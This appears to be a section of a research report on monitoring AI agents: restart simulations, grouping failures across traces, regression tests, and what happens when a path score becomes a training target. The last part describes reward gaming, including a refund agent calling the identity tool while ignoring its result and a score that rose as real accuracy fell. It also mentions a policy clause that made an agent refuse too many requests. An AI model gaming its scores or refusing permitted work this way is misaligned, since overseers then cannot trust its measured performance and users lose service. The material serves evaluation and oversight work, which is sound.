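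Researchers tested whether the early part of a run could separate successful from failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, a small language model trained to do this had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, and simpler predictors did no better. In the largest set of runs, 88% of the agents still working had already run a test by that point, and 33% had edited code. The AUROC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then 77% of the runs had finished.

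Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recordings to simulate restarts. In one simulation, each task had a limit of 75,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the software restarted the half of the runs with the worst scores. With SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, and the model Qwen3.5, this solved 20.7% of tasks at an average of 69,900 tokens. Letting every run continue solved 28.7% at an average of 68,100 tokens. A restarted agent has only 55,000 tokens left and has to explore the code again.

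Continuing was better than restarting in 216 of 224 simulated setups and exactly tied with it in seven. In the remaining setup, restarting increased the share of tasks solved by less than 0.01 percentage points, at a slightly higher cost.

The simulation also shows how a useless monitor can seem to work. In two of the four combinations, restarts chosen by score solved up to two percentage points more tasks than the same number of random restarts. Almost all of this gain came from leaving easy tasks alone rather than from recognizing bad attempts. A company that compared its monitor only with random restarts would not see that it could save more by switching the monitor off.

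These results agree with those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, but the two studies share an author and some runs. The agents used open-weight models, and every restart started from scratch. Restarting may work better if the new attempt keeps the old one's work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that raised success from 66.6% to 71.8% by giving the new attempt the stopped run's edits, while restarting without them reached 66.8%.

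### Finding patterns across many traces

Most findings are useful only after the run has ended, when developers can look for the same fault in other traces. OpenAI's *Macro Evals for Agentic Systems* (May 2026) gives a worked example of this, in which a group of agents handles simulated orders for electric cars by checking prices, parts, factory capacity and regulations. Of the 1,000 orders, 992 left a complete trace.

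1. An automatic grader checks each run on five questions, such as whether the evidence supports the final decision and whether the right specialist agents took part.
2. Software condenses each trace into a short summary of the order, the handoffs between agents, the problems found and the outcome.
3. It converts the summaries of runs with a sign of trouble into lists of numbers and groups those that lie close together. In this example, the groups include pricing errors and orders that agents rerouted to another factory.
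4. It ranks the groups by how common and how severe they are.
5. It compares how often a pattern occurs in different kinds of order. If rerouting makes up 10% of all the grouped runs but 30% of those with a missing part, for example, developers should look first at how the agents handle missing parts.
6. For the top group, it works backward from the point where a problem appeared and lists the earlier steps that people should inspect.

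OpenAI presents the list in step 6 as a guide for inspection, not as proof of the cause. Because the orders are simulated, the example shows how the method works but not how well it finds real faults.

The method can miss rare violations. By default, a group needs at least 24 traces, about 2.4% of the 992, so a fault that affects 1% of runs would be left ungrouped or mixed into another group. The ranking also favors common problems, so a company still needs separate checks for its most serious rules.

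Taxi, a system Dar (2026) describes for the security company Rival, groups individual steps instead of whole runs. This can reveal, for instance, that thousands of runs contain the same unnecessary lookup. The grouping needs no language model, so Taxi can cover every step at low cost. A model only names the groups from a few samples. Dar warns that long texts are difficult to group, and that old groups may fit badly once the agents' behavior changes.

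People can also build the categories by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading a varied sample of the company's own traces, making notes on each failure, and sorting the notes into five to ten themes. Published lists of failures are a poor substitute because they come from other agents doing other work. Nobody has tested the common advice to start with at least 100 traces.

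### Turning findings into regression tests

A regression test checks that a fault which developers have fixed does not return. For the early refund, a developer could build one as follows:

1. Save the customer's request and the state of the account before the run, and replace the personal data.
2. Write the rule as a check: no refund before a passed identity check.
3. Confirm that the old version of the agent fails the test, since otherwise the test doesn't reproduce the fault.
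4. Run the corrected agent several times, because it may pass once by luck.
5. Add similar requests with other amounts, customers and wording.

The last step guards against a fix that works only for the original request. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates this step by keeping the condition that triggered a failure and changing the rest of the task. For example, if an agent computed a total but did not save the report, it has to do other calculations in the new tasks and save the results.

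Old traces are enough to test a new rule. Comparing two versions of an agent requires fresh runs of the new one, though recorded runs of the old one can be reused (*AgentAssay*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for a regression test. That is enough to detect a large change, but even with 50 runs of each version, a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% could easily be due to chance.

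A single failed run is even weaker evidence. When Explyt ran the same agent five times on the 32 *AgentLens* sessions, 16 sessions passed the formal checks in some runs and failed in others. Explyt's regular test runs have still caught real faults. For example, a new version crashed when it made several tool calls at once. The final answer showed little sign of the crash, but the judge found it by reviewing the path.

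Overall pass rates can hide a fault if a change also fixes something else. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) planted faults in customer-service agents. One fault removed a policy clause that had led the agent to refuse too many requests, and results improved on the 13 tasks it affected. Another raised the share of conversations that the agent transferred to a person from 36% to 84%, but the generated tests did not track transfers.

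*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case from deployment, an agent that drafts tax returns for a network of accounting firms. The agent processed 7,000 returns in one season. Software compared each draft with the return the accountant filed and grouped the differences. People then separated real errors from accountants' preferences and from values that had changed elsewhere in the process.

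The team turned recurring errors into tests. When accountants kept filling in the number of days a property was rented out, the team built a set of examples of that error. Codex looked for the cause, proposed a correction, and ran the new and older tests before an engineer reviewed the change. Within six weeks, the share of returns with at least 75% of fields correct rose from about a quarter to 86%. The companies that built the system published these figures and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests.

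### What happens when a path score becomes a target?

Once people or training software try to raise a score, it may stop measuring what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a refund agent earns points for calling the identity tool, it could learn to call the tool and ignore the result. A team with a target for fewer violations could loosen the judge's criteria or reclassify serious faults as minor ones.

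Developers already train agents on path scores. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, scores a coding agent's whole path against weighted criteria. In the AgentLTL experiment, a model trained partly on compliance became more compliant and more accurate on workflows that were not in its training data.

*AdaptEvo* (2026) describes a training run for content moderation in which the average path score rose from 0.914 to 0.975, while agreement with the reference decisions fell from 0.615 to 0.464. The scoring criteria may have been too lenient, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, and the reference decisions were imperfect.

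*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score with falling independent results as a warning sign. This sign misses cases where an agent exploits a weakness from the start or raises its score without doing worse work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that the usual training charts won't show the problem, and that developers often skip the separate evaluation that would.

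The usual safeguard is to keep some checks out of the score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this with a second, stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the model on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers count how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. A company could similarly reserve some test cases and have people read a random sample of traces, without using either to train agents or reward teams.

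The agent should still know every rule, since the company is withholding only the test. If developers change the agent each time it fails a reserved check, that check gradually becomes another target, and they need to replace it with new cases.
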